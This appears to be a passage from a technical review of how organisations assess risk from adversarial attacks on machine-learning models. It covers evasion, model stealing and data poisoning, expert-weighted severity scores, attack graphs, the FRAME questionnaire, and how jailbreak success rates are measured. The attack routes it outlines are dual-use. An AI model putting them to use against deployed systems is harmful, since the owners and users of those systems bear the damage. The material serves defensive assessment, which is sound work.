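The definition of "white-box" can also change whether an attack counts as realistic. Raff and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the model and has a copy of the training data. The attack on Gmail's file-type model required the published parameters but no training data, so under a strict reading it would be grey-box, and therefore "realistic". Yet they classify the Cylance case as white-box without describing any access to training data. An assessor can avoid depending on the definition by listing what the attack requires and checking how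 an outsider could get each item.

The verdict does not hold for a system if outsiders can easily get its parameters and using them is no harder than the best alternative. Cylance meets both conditions, since adding strings is easier than rewriting malware. Gmail met the first, but the second is in dispute. Nasr and colleagues describe the usual ways of disguising malware as laborious, while Raff and colleagues think that packing tools make it easy, and neither group compared the effort involved. The verdict is more plausible for systems that keep their model private, as most of those in Grosse and colleagues' survey did.

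### Model stealing and the cost of building your own

Raff and colleagues doubt that anyone would bother to steal a model. They argue that a copy can at best equal the original, so the thief always lags behind the owner. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, which Microsoft licensed exclusively in 2020. They say volunteers released a free model with much of the same capability about a year later.

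Their main test case is *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020). Wallace and colleagues sent sentences to the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran and trained their own models on the translations they got back. They measured quality with BLEU, a standard score for how closely a translation matches one made by a person. For English to German, the copies scored within 0.6 BLEU points of the originals, which scored between 27.8 and 32.9.

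Raff and colleagues object that this covers one pair of languages, while such services support more than 100 languages. Copying every pair would take over 5,000 repetitions, and at that scale a thief might as well build a translation system from scratch. Whether this is right depends heavily on how the thief collects the data. Wallace and colleagues estimated the cost for English to German, leaving out the cost of training:

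| Way of collecting the data | One language pair | 5,000 pairs at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| Automated use of a free online demo | About $10 | About $50,000 |
| Bing's paid service | $6,000 | $30 million |
| Google's paid service | $12,803 | About $64 million |

The last column is a simple multiplication, and collecting suitable sentences in every language would add to the cost. Still, the range is wide enough to change the conclusion. Copying the whole service looks unattractive if the provider blocks automated use of its free demo, but the data are almost free if it doesn't.

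A thief may also want only one language pair. For Nepali to English, Google's system scored 22.1, the copy scored 22.0, and the best publicly available system scored 15.1. Someone who needed a good Nepali-to-English translator in 2020 would have done far better by copying Google's system than by using the best public one. The argument that building a system is easier than copying one works best where good public alternatives already exist.

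Some attackers copy a model to prepare attacks on the original, rather than to use the copy as a product. Wallace and colleagues used their copies to prepare small changes to input text that also caused errors in the original services. When they replaced 100°F with 102°F in an English sentence, Google's service gave the temperature in German as 22°C, which is about 72°F. A model built from scratch would be less useful for this purpose. In a controlled experiment, copies agreed with the original more closely than two models trained on the same data agreed with each other.

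The verdict "solvable" therefore combines two claims that an assessor should check separately. The first is that the owner can protect the training data with differential privacy. This lowers the likelihood of a successful attack only if the owner has applied it, so a model without it should get a higher likelihood rating. The second is that thieves have no reason to copy the model. An assessor could disprove this for a given service by showing that the full cost of copying, including training and legal risk, is lower than the cost of building an equally good model. Evidence that people are copying models anyway, as AI companies have since reported, could also disprove it.

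### Poisoning

The near-zero rating for poisoning rests on general arguments about effort and one study. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested tools meant to help people avoid facial recognition. One of these, Fawkes, had more than 500,000 downloads. A user runs a photograph through the tool before posting it online, and the tool makes small changes meant to spoil any face-recognition model trained on the picture. If this works, the model later fails to recognise the user in an unaltered photograph.

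The tools failed because the user can't improve the changes to a photograph once the company collecting the photographs has copied it, but the company can choose a new training method at any time. It can use the tool itself to produce altered photographs and train its model to ignore the changes. It can also wait for a newer model. A face-recognition model published in March 2021 defeated Fawkes, which had come out in July 2020. In Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' experiments, training a model to resist the changes didn't have to reduce its accuracy on unaltered photographs.

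This is good evidence about people protecting their own pictures, but it is a narrow basis for rating all poisoning. Fawkes users need the effect to last for years, against every future model, and they use a public tool that developers of face-recognition models can study. A saboteur may need to affect only one version of a model for a week and has no reason to publish the method. Someone planting a backdoor also controls the later input that contains the trigger, while a Fawkes user can't choose which photograph a security camera takes.

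The choice of cases also favours a low rating for poisoning. Raff and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Twitter users taught it to produce racist messages. They left it out of their case studies because the users relied on human effort rather than an attack algorithm. That distinction doesn't matter for a risk assessment, since Microsoft was harmed either way. Raff and colleagues' table of cases lists two under poisoning, but one is a printed patch worn on a hat, which alters an input and is therefore evasion, and the other is exposed facial-recognition data, which they describe only as a leak.

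Raff and colleagues recommend that owners cryptographically sign each item of training data together with its label. Any later change to either would invalidate the signature. This is a strong defence against someone who breaks into the data store, but it can't show that an item was already poisoned when the company collected it. They acknowledge this gap and argue that an attacker would then need a stronger attack or a job as a labeller. Grosse and colleagues found that many companies take some of their training data from public sources, which exposes them to poisoning before collection.

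The near-zero rating would no longer hold for a company if an attack needed no more data than an outsider could realistically plant in the company's sources, and still worked after the company's checks and next retraining. Newer experiments have needed far less altered data than older ones. The rating also applies only if the company isn't negligent, so an assessor has to check for practices like Microsoft's decision to let Tay learn from live messages without human approval.

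### Which organisations should harden their models

Raff and colleagues make stronger recommendations for three groups: governments and their suppliers, organisations such as banks where a successful attack would bring a large reward, and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They advise these groups to list their models and the plausible attacks on each, harden the models at highest risk, and change the surrounding process where that is cheaper than hardening the model. For Tay, it would have been cheaper to have people review new data and new model versions before release.

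Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to hardening, the middle step. They suggest using knowledge of the particular task, which can produce a defence that is stronger and needs fewer resources than a general-purpose method.

They also recommend that every company check a random sample of its model's predictions by hand, since this gives an upper bound on how common attacks are. If a company checks 3,000 randomly chosen inputs and finds no attacks, it can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of all inputs. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks 100 times as harmful as ordinary errors, Raff and colleagues' formula gives a tolerable loss of about 8.6 points at a 0.1% attack rate. To bring the bound below 0.01%, and the tolerable loss below about one point, the company would have to check about 30,000 inputs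 without finding an attack.

The reviewers must be able to recognise an attack, which takes more than correcting a wrong label because a well-made attack may look like an ordinary mistake. The sample also describes only the period it comes from, and the share of attacks can rise quickly after someone publishes a working method, as Skylight Cyber did with Cylance.

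## Ranking attacks by expert comparison

Raff and colleagues filled in their grid from their own judgement. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) had already tried a more systematic approach in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. They asked several experts the same short questions and calculated a severity score for each type of attack from the answers. They modelled their scoring system on CVSS, the scale for software flaws, which has no entries for training data or queries to a model.

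### The parts of the score

The score has four top-level categories. The attacker model covers the access and knowledge that an attack requires. Impact is the kind of harm, which can be tampering with the model's outputs, making the system unusable (denial of service) or disclosing information. Complexity depends on how the owner trains and releases models, since checks during that process can stop an attack. Performance is how well the attack works. Greater impact and better performance raise the severity score, while greater complexity and a need for more access or knowledge lower it.

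The attacker model is divided into access and knowledge, each of which covers both data and model. For example, finding out which public model a company uses counts as knowledge, while opening the copy on its server counts as access. Bitton and colleagues list 11 kinds of access and 8 kinds of knowledge. One entry in each list stands for having everything, which leaves 17 individual items. Some differ only slightly, such as access to a service that returns only a decision, like "spam", and access to one that also returns the model's confidence in each possible answer.

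### From pairwise questions to weights

The analytic hierarchy process asks experts to compare two things at a time, because few could say directly what share of an attack's difficulty comes from getting hold of the training data. In the study, for example, experts judged whether it is harder for an attacker to get data similar to the training data or to manipulate what a sensor records, and by how much. *On the Measurement of Intangibles* (Saaty, 2013), by the method's developer, describes the usual scale, which runs from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme difference).

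Comparing every pair of n items takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, or 136 for the 17 kinds of access and knowledge. The hierarchy reduces this number because experts compare items only within the same group, and then compare the groups. If the 17 items formed three groups of four and one of five, the experts would need 28 questions within the groups and 6 between them.

In an invented example, an expert compares three kinds of access. She thinks the model file is 3 times as hard to obtain as the training data and 5 times as hard as the ability to send queries. She also thinks the training data are twice as hard to obtain as queries. Each row of the table shows how many times harder that item is than the item at the top of the column:

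| | Model file | Training data | Queries | Product of the row | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Training data | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Queries | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

Each weight is the cube root divided by the sum of the three cube roots, 3.80. This shortcut is exact for three items. For larger tables, the method uses the principal eigenvector, the set of weights that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table.

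An item's final weight is its weight within its group multiplied by the weights of the groups above it. If the model file has a weight of 0.65 within access, access has a weight of 0.8 within the attacker model, and the attacker model has a weight of 0.5 in the whole score, the model file's final weight is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.26.

The expert's answers don't quite fit together. If the model file is 3 times as hard to obtain as the training data, and the training data twice as hard as queries, then the model file should be 6 times as hard as queries, but she said 5. The consistency ratio measures such mismatches. For three items, it starts from:

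d = cube root of (3 × 2 ÷ 5) = 1.063

λ = 1 + d + 1/d = 3.004

Consistency index = (λ − 3) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.0018

Perfectly consistent answers would give λ = 3 and an index of 0. The consistency ratio is the index divided by the average index of randomly filled tables, which is about 0.48 for three items, according to figures in *Mathematical Decision Making* (Klutho, 2013). The expert's ratio is about 0.004, far below the usual limit of 0.1. If she had instead said that queries were twice as hard to obtain as the training data, her answers would have contradicted each other and the ratio would have been about 0.17.

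Saaty recommends finding the most inconsistent answer and asking whether the person wants to change it. If the person changes no answers, the decision should wait until they understand the problem better. In the study by Bitton and colleagues, the software checked the ratio as each expert worked, and experts whose ratio exceeded 0.1 had to revise their answers. Saaty recommends stricter limits for short lists, such as 0.05 for three items, the number of impacts the experts compared.

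A low ratio shows only that an expert's answers are consistent with one another. An expert who got every comparison backwards would have the same ratio as one who got them all right.

### What the eight experts thought

Eight experts in security and adversarial machine learning completed the questionnaire. Bitton and colleagues measured their agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.75, and they treat anything above 0.6 as strong agreement. With eight experts, a W of 0.75 means the average correlation between pairs of rankings was about 0.71.

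Averaging the experts' weights gave the following results for the attacker model. A higher weight means the item is harder to obtain.

| Access to | Weight | Knowledge of | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed model file | 0.144 | The exact model | 0.031 |
| The system's predictions | 0.040 | The raw data | 0.025 |
| Queries that return confidence scores | 0.039 | The prepared training data | 0.022 |
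| The labels | 0.038 | The training settings | 0.014 |
| The validation data | 0.038 | The learning algorithm | 0.006 |
| The prepared training data | 0.037 | Statistical properties of the data | 0.004 |
| The raw data | 0.025 | The task | 0.002 |
| Queries that return only a decision | 0.020 | | |
| What a sensor records | 0.008 | | |
| Data similar to the training data | 0.004 | | |
| Total | 0.393 | Total | 0.104 |

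Access has almost four times the weight of knowledge. Together they make up about half the score, compared with 0.24 for complexity and 0.17 for impact. That leaves about 0.09 for performance if the weights add up to 1. Within complexity, the experts thought the biggest obstacle was A/B testing, in which the owner tries a new model on a small share of live inputs and compares it with the old one before switching.

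Bitton and colleagues call the result severity, but it depends more on what the attacker needs than on the harm done. An assessor who multiplied it by a separate estimate of likelihood would count the attacker's difficulties twice.

Access to a sensor gets a weight of only 0.008 because it is easy to stand in front of a camera. The experts rated only the effort of reaching the sensor, not the work of making an attack succeed there.

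These weights led to the following scores for different attacks:

| Attack | Severity score |
|---|---|
| Model stealing through queries | 8.0 |
| Evasion using only the model's decisions | 7.9 |
| Membership inference through queries | 7.7 |
| Evasion using the model's confidence scores | 7.6 |
| Model theft by breaking into the server | 7.0 |
| White-box evasion | 6.9 |
| Poisoning prepared on a surrogate | 6.3–6.8 |
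| White-box poisoning | 5.6 |

Bitton and colleagues say that the top attacks score high because they require little, and that poisoning scores low because the attacker must be able to write to the training set. They name evasion prepared on a surrogate model trained with similar data as one of the three most severe attacks, but their table gives it only 7.1. The same attack prepared with the real training data gets 7.6. The two scores may have been switched, because the experts considered similar data among the easiest things to obtain, but even 7.6 would not put the similar-data attack in the top three.

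Model stealing comes first in Bitton and colleagues' ranking, while Raff and colleagues doubt that anyone would bother with it. Both can be right, because Bitton and colleagues rate what an attacker needs to steal a model and Raff and colleagues consider why anyone would want to. In the chain A × C × S, the attacker model is evidence about C, but the score does not measure motive, which affects A.

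The scores are also too close together to serve as likelihoods. Evasion that uses only the model's decisions scores 7.9 and white-box evasion 6.9, a difference of about 14%, but Grosse and colleagues found the conditions for black-box evasion about eight times as often as those for white-box evasion. The scores are close partly because each is a weighted average, so one missing precondition can't bring it near zero.

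### Adding the deployment with an attack graph

A severity score is the same for every company, but a company's network determines whether an attacker can get what the attack requires. To account for this, Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source program that builds attack graphs. An attack graph shows every route an attacker could take to a goal, given the software on each machine, its known flaws and the connections the firewalls allow.

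The program works from rules. A rule for ordinary software might be that an attacker can take control of a server if they can reach it over the network and it runs a program with a certain flaw. The extension adds rules for machine learning. Evasion using only the model's decisions requires that the model be vulnerable and that the attacker can send it queries and knows what task it performs. Poisoning has more preconditions, including write access to the training data and labels and a model that the owner keeps retraining. An attack appears in the graph only if some route meets all its preconditions.

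Their example is a company with a public website and a prediction service that customers can query over the internet. The training data are in an internal database, and a server retrains the model from them every hour. An attacker wants the model to misclassify an input and has two routes:

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Pose as a customer, send queries and alter an input until the model gets it wrong | Take over the web server, break into the database from there, alter the training data and wait for retraining |
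| Likelihood | 0.61 | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 |
| Impact | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Risk | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Poisoning has twice the impact of evasion but half the risk, because three separate attacks must all succeed. If the company repairs the flaw in its web server, this poisoning route disappears from the graph, but the evasion route remains as long as customers can query the service.

When either of two routes is enough, the program adds their likelihoods and subtracts the chance that both succeed. Here the result is 0.61 + 0.15 − 0.61 × 0.15 = 0.67. Closing the evasion route would lower the likelihood to 0.15, but repairing the web server would lower it only to 0.61. The calculation assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently and that somebody attempts the attack, so it estimates C and S but leaves out A.

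The order of the two routes is less certain than the table suggests. The values 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 are constants from an older version of CVSS, not measured success rates. The example sensibly assigns 0.35 to an attack with low performance, but the paper's formula assigns 0.35 to high performance and 0.71 to low. Following the formula as printed would give poisoning a likelihood of 0.31 and a risk of 0.20, about the same risk as evasion. The example also treats tampering and denial of service as equally serious, although the experts gave tampering nearly three times the weight.

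The graph is still useful without exact numbers, because it shows which repairs would block an attack. However, it shows only routes that someone has described to the program. If the company also trained on public web pages, an attacker could poison the model without touching the web server, but the graph would omit this route unless the assessor had entered the source of the data. Bitton and colleagues acknowledge that such tools need regular updates as new techniques appear.

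### Agreement and accuracy

The experts' agreement would be stronger evidence if someone had compared their weights with what real attackers manage to obtain. Weights derived from comparisons can be accurate. In an experiment Saaty describes, his children, aged five and seven, stood beside a lamp and compared the brightness of four chairs at different distances. The resulting weights roughly followed the physical law that brightness falls with the square of the distance. Unlike the children, who could see the chairs, security experts seldom see attackers at work. Eight experts who have read the same research may also share the same mistakes.

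Grosse and colleagues' later survey provides a partial check on the experts' weights. Outsiders rarely had either the model or the training data along with a way to submit inputs, which supports the experts' view that both are hard to obtain. But the two combinations were nearly equally common, although the experts gave access to the model file almost four times the weight of access to the training data. The survey and the weights could differ without either being wrong, because the survey counts open systems and the weights describe effort.

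Adding separate weights can also overstate the difficulty of poisoning, as adding points can under the vehicle standard. Access to the training data and access to the labels have a combined weight of 0.075, but an attacker who breaks into a database that holds both gets them in one step.

The weights date from 2021, and the list of attacks doesn't include prompt injection, so the attack using the job applicant's doctored CV has no score. The low scores for poisoning also predate experiments in which attackers needed to alter much less data.

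Even up-to-date weights could not suit every deployment. Access to training data is hard to get at a bank that keeps its records private, but every Twitter user who talked to Microsoft's chatbot Tay had it. Saaty notes that the importance of criteria varies from decision to decision. A company could therefore ask people who know its systems the same questions, and look most closely at the comparisons where their answers differ from those of the eight experts.

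## Scoring feasibility from a questionnaire and published results

System owners usually know who can reach their system, but few are experts in attacks on machine learning. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes an automated method for them. The owners fill in a questionnaire, and the software combines their answers with success rates from published papers to give each attack a risk score from 0 to 10.

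### The questionnaire and the map of preconditions

The questionnaire has 33 questions. Eleven ask how severe various harms would be, such as a leak of training data or wrong outputs for inputs the attacker chooses. Eighteen ask about conditions that help or hinder an attack, and four ask about the model, its task, its data and its field. The software converts the answers about harm and conditions into numbers from 0 to 1.

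System owners fill in the questionnaire for one specific attacker at a time. One test system was a model that scores product reviews on a shopping site, which then shows the highest-scoring reviews first. The attacker was someone who posts reviews while posing as a buyer. They can easily submit a review and see where it appears in the list, but can't see its score. The owners would have to fill in the questionnaire again for a different attacker, such as an employee who manages the training data.

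ChatGPT rewrites the questions to suit the system. For the shopping site, the general question of how easily the attacker can manipulate the model's inputs digitally becomes one about how easily the attacker can submit new reviews.

Shapira and colleagues drew up a fixed map of what each attack requires and what harm it does, based on the research literature and refined with experts. For evasion that uses only the model's decisions, the map lists four conditions that matter in a digital attack: whether the owner designs the model's input features by hand, how well the system checks incoming data, what feedback users get, and how easily the attacker can submit an input. It lists nine for poisoning prepared on a surrogate, including access to the training data and labels.

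The map covers 78 attacks, of which 56 are variants of poisoning and only five are evasion attacks. Prompt injection is missing, although owners can select "LLM" as their model's task. An assessor rating the job applicant's doctored CV would have to use one of the evasion entries, whose success rates come from a different kind of attack.

The map also leaves out some obstacles. It includes how often the owner retrains the model as a condition for many poisoning attacks but not for evasion, so FRAME would give evasion the same feasibility whether the owner retrained the model daily or never. In elShehaby and Matrawy's test on network traffic, however, a single retraining largely defeated an evasion attack prepared the day before.

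### From answers to a risk score

The software first multiplies the answers for all the conditions an attack depends on:

F = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Each s is one answer on the scale from 0 to 1. If every condition scores 0.8, the product is 0.41 for an attack with four conditions and 0.13 for one with nine. The software calculates F separately for digital and physical attacks.

It then takes the logarithm of each product and stretches the results so that they run from 0 to 1:

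N = (log(F + ε) − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

"Lowest" and "highest" are the smallest and largest values of log(F + ε) among all the attacks on the system. The small constant ε is there because zero has no logarithm. Next, the software multiplies N by R, the success rate estimated from published papers, and combines the digital and physical results:

L = N × R

Overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − L for digital attacks) × (1 − L for physical attacks)

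Risk score = 10 × overall likelihood × impact

In the chain A × C × S, F is mainly evidence about the preconditions (C), and R is mainly evidence about success (S). The formula has no term for A, the chance of an attempt. The owners name an attacker, but the questionnaire doesn't cover what that attacker would gain.

The printed formula for impact contains an error. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the severity ratings for each kind of harm an attack does, the paper gives:

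Impact = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × …

With this formula, an attack with one harm of severity 0.9 has an impact of 0.1, and adding a second harm of severity 0.5 lowers the impact to 0.05. But Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with both the number of harms and their severity. They presumably meant one minus this product, which gives 0.9 for the single harm and 0.95 for both. Using the formula as printed would move the most harmful attacks towards the bottom of the ranking.

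### Setting impossible attacks to zero

A single answer of 0 makes the whole product 0. Some attacks are impossible even though none of the answers is 0. For example, an attacker who needs the model's confidence scores can't proceed if users see only its decisions, but "decisions only" still counts as some feedback. FRAME therefore has two extra rules:

- An attack that uses confidence scores gets a risk score of 0 unless the attacker can see those scores, or has full access to the model's workings, during training or use.
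- A white-box attack gets 0 unless the attacker has complete knowledge of the model or full access to its workings.

These rules can remove an attack from the list altogether, which Bitton and colleagues' weighted average can't do.

The paper's main text treats white-box attacks as infeasible whenever users see only decisions, but its appendix counts them as feasible if the attacker has complete knowledge from another source. The appendix's rule is better because an outsider could prepare a white-box attack on Gmail's published file-type model without any detailed feedback from Gmail.

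### How the scaling changes the order

The scaling step can reverse the order of two attacks. In an invented example, three attacks have feasibility products of 0.4, 0.04 and 0.004. Each is ten times smaller than the one before, so their logarithms are equally spaced and the scaled values are 1, 0.5 and 0 (if ε is negligible):

| Attack | Feasibility product F | Success rate R | F × R | Scaled feasibility N | N × R |
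|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Harder | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Hardest | 0.004 | 0.9 | 0.0036 | 0 | 0 |

Without scaling, the easy attack ranks first by a wide margin. Scaling puts the harder attack ahead because it shrinks a tenfold difference in feasibility to a twofold one. The hardest attack gets 0 even though it is possible. If the assessor removed it from the list, the harder attack would become the least feasible and its score would drop from 0.45 to 0.

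The order also depends on ε if the list includes an impossible attack. An impossible attack has an F of 0, so log ε becomes the lowest value and every other attack moves up. Shapira and colleagues don't say what value they used. Adding one impossible attack to the example gives these likelihoods:

| Value of ε | Easy | Harder | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.000001 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
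| 0.000000001 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

When ε is one in a million, the hardest attack ranks above the easy one, even though the easy one is a hundred times more feasible. As ε shrinks further, the scaled feasibility of every possible attack approaches 1, and the likelihoods come to depend almost entirely on published success rates. This is likely to matter in practice, because the questionnaire offers answers such as "not possible" and "no feedback", which could easily produce an F of 0.

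When no attack can take a physical form, as with online reviews, the highest and lowest values are equal and the formula divides by zero. The software must handle that case separately.

The resulting likelihood is relative to the other attacks on the same system, so it is not a probability. The most feasible attack always has an N of 1, even if it is very difficult, so a well-protected system can get the same scores as an exposed one. If all three products in the first table were a thousand times smaller, the scaled values would still be 1, 0.5 and 0, provided ε was small enough.

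The score is suitable only for ranking attacks on one system by one attacker. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a company with several models could merge the models' risks into a single list ordered by severity, but such a list could put a minor risk to a well-protected model above a serious risk to an exposed one. A company that wants to compare the cost of defences across systems needs estimates in common units. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attack* (2026) has an aim closer to this, and uses Monte Carlo simulation (repeating a calculation many times with random values) to guide security spending.

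### Where the success rates come from

Shapira and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers on attacks and kept those published since 2010 in selected conferences and journals. They then used ChatGPT-4o to extract details of each attack, including the models and data involved, whether it was white-box or black-box, and its success rate.

To estimate R, the software looks for records that match both the attack and the system. If it finds any, it uses only those. Otherwise it relaxes the criteria step by step and takes a weighted average of the results:

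R = (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

B is the average success rate of the records found at each step, and w is that step's weight, which is larger for closer matches. For example, if close matches average 40% with a weight of 2 and looser matches average 90% with a weight of 1, R is about 57%.

The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and gave each an accuracy score, with an average of 0.8. This average doesn't show whether the mistakes were in the success rates or in less important details. A wrong success rate has little effect within a large batch, but it could determine R by itself if only one record matches the system exactly. A correct rate can also cause errors if the record describes the wrong kind of model, because the software may then apply the rate to the wrong systems.

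Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%, which leaves less than a quarter for all other fields, including text, speech and networks. Only 4% of the records concern availability attacks, such as inputs that slow a model down. For many systems, the software must therefore rely on published attacks that match only loosely.

The published risk scores suggest that this happened. Evasion using only the model's decisions scored 7.48 for both an email malware classifier and a model that ranks product images. It scored 5.984, exactly 80% as much, for both shopping models that process text. If this attack was the most feasible on all four systems, N was 1, and only the success rate and the impact affected the score. A single success rate of 74.8%, with an impact of 1 for the first two systems and 0.8 for the others, would produce all four scores. Other combinations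 are possible, but separate evidence about emails, images and reviews would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

### The bias in published success rates

Researchers are more likely to write up successful attacks, and journals are more likely to accept them, so a dataset of published attacks contains too few failures. Even an accurate success rate may not apply to a deployed system.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* measured this second problem. The researchers first rebuilt three published attacks and tested them under the original conditions:

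| Attack | Published success rate | Success rate when rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

The published success rates were about right, or even too low, for the academic models. But against four commercial car models, only 2 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car had any effect. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

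Dividing every published rate by eight can't correct for this, because the overall figure combines many complete failures with a few attacks that worked every time, including one for which the original paper had reported a rate below 20%. The direction of the error also depends on the attacker's goal. Because the cars remember signs, an attacker has to succeed at every moment of possible detection to hide a real sign, but only once to show a false one. Over ten independent moments, a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each one gives a 35% chance overall, while a 10% chance of showing a false sign at each one gives 65%.

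Success rates for attacks on language models are hard to average because papers count success differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one jailbreak scored 89% and another 31%. The first method generated 392 replies to each harmful request and counted a success if the best one passed, while the second generated only one reply per request. They also sent unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each and got at least one harmful reply for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of that model, which judged success differently, reported 88% for its best jailbreak. Shapira and colleagues don't include the number of tries in the fields they list for each record, so FRAME could average 89% and 31% as if they measured the same thing.

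Errors by the judge distort the rates too. If t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then:

Measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that correcting for attacks wrongly counted as successes sharply lowered the success rates of several attacks. In one comparison, the attack that had seemed best ranked last after the correction.

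Some published success rates are out of date. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that one jailbreak's success rate against OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after the researchers released the attack prompts, probably because of safety patches. Other rates may be too low because of poor software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a comparison of 102 attacks on image models, in which some attacks crashed because of bugs and seemingly minor differences between implementations could greatly change how robust a model appeared.

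An assessor can check how much these problems matter by ranking the attacks twice, once with the published success rates and once with the same rate for every attack. In the invented example, the harder attack ranks first with the published rates, but the easier one ranks first with equal rates. The assessor should then test both attacks on the actual system before deciding which to defend against.

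### Adding a defence to the score

Shapira and colleagues also show how to update a score after the owner adds a defence, using the example of training the model on attacked inputs. For each attack that this defence is known to reduce, the software multiplies the old risk score by the published success rate against models trained this way. In the review example that rate is 30%, so the scores of the two evasion attacks fall from 5.984 to 1.795 and from 5.593 to 1.678. The two attacks drop from the top of the list to fourth and fifth place, behind two attacks that slow the system down and one that steals the model.

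This calculation counts the success rate twice, because the old score already includes R. When all attacks are digital, the correct update is:

New score = old score × new success rate ÷ old success rate

If the old rate was 60%, a new rate of 30% should halve the score for the main evasion attack to 2.99. Evasion would then remain the greatest risk, just ahead of a slowdown attack at 2.85. If the old rate was the 74.8% suggested by the pattern in the scores, the correct score is 2.40 and evasion does fall to fourth place. An owner who relied on the published formula could move on to the next risk too early.

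### The evaluation on six systems

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems. Developers and researchers who worked closely with each system filled in the questionnaire, then said whether they agreed that the highest-ranked attacks were the most serious risks. They agreed in all six cases, although for the image-ranking model the reported agreement covers only the top three attacks.

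Three experts in adversarial machine learning then read the system descriptions and FRAME's results, discussed them as a group and filled in one joint questionnaire. They rated the ranking as a whole, and also rated the top five attacks for the accuracy of their scores and their relevance to the system. All ratings are out of 10:

| System | Named attacker | Highest risk score | Ranking | Accuracy of attack scores | Relevance of attacks |
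|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review scoring | Person posing as a buyer | 5.984 | 9 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Email malware detection | Outside sender | 7.48 | 9 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Traffic steering in a mobile network | Malicious devices | 7.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Product image ranking | Seller | 7.48 | 8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Satellite beam control | Infected devices | 7.389 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Product relevance | Seller | 5.984 | 8 | 9.4 | 8.2 |

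The evaluation measured only whether people found the results convincing, although the paper's abstract reports "exceptional accuracy". The owners had supplied the severity ratings, so they were likely to agree with a ranking that reflected those ratings. The experts saw FRAME's answers before giving their opinions, and because they answered jointly, nobody can tell how much they would have agreed with one another. A better test would have each expert rank the attacks separately, without seeing FRAME's results, and then compare those rankings with FRAME's.

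The evaluation also doesn't compare the method with a simple baseline. Evasion using only the model's decisions ranked first for five of the six systems, so the experts might have been almost as satisfied with a fixed list that put that attack at the top, which would need no questionnaire or dataset.

Some evidence suggests that FRAME can distinguish serious attacks from minor ones. For the product-relevance model, it ranked an attack that reconstructs training data fifth, with a score of 1.468. The experts rated that attack's relevance at 2 out of 10 and considered FRAME's low score appropriate.

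The experts also suggested adding a question about the number of queries, because monitoring may catch an attacker who sends many. This could change the results considerably, since the attack that ranked first for five systems works by submitting one variation after another. Currently, a shop that lets each account post one review a week could get the same score as a shop with no limit.

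## How the rule for combining factors changes the ranking

FRAME multiplies its answers, Bitton and colleagues use a weighted average, and the vehicle standard adds points. The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two attacks even when the score for each factor stays the same.

### Average, product and minimum

Suppose two attacks each have three requirements, and an assessor estimates the chance that an attacker meets each requirement. Attack A scores 0.6 on all three. Attack B scores 1, 1 and 0.1. Attack B could be the one with printed glasses, if anyone can buy a printer and walk up to the gate but only one attacker in ten can get the model's parameters.

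| Rule | Attack A (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Attack B (1, 1, 0.1) | An impossible attack (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Product | 0.216 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |

The average ranks attack B first because its two easy requirements offset the hard one. But an attacker who lacks the parameters cannot carry out B, even with a printer. The average even ranks an attack that nobody can carry out above attack A.

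The product is the right rule when the attacker needs everything, provided that each score is conditional on the earlier ones, as in A × C × S. If the assessor scored the requirements separately and they aren't independent, the true chance can lie anywhere between two limits:

Sum of the scores − (number of requirements − 1) ≤ chance of meeting them all ≤ lowest score

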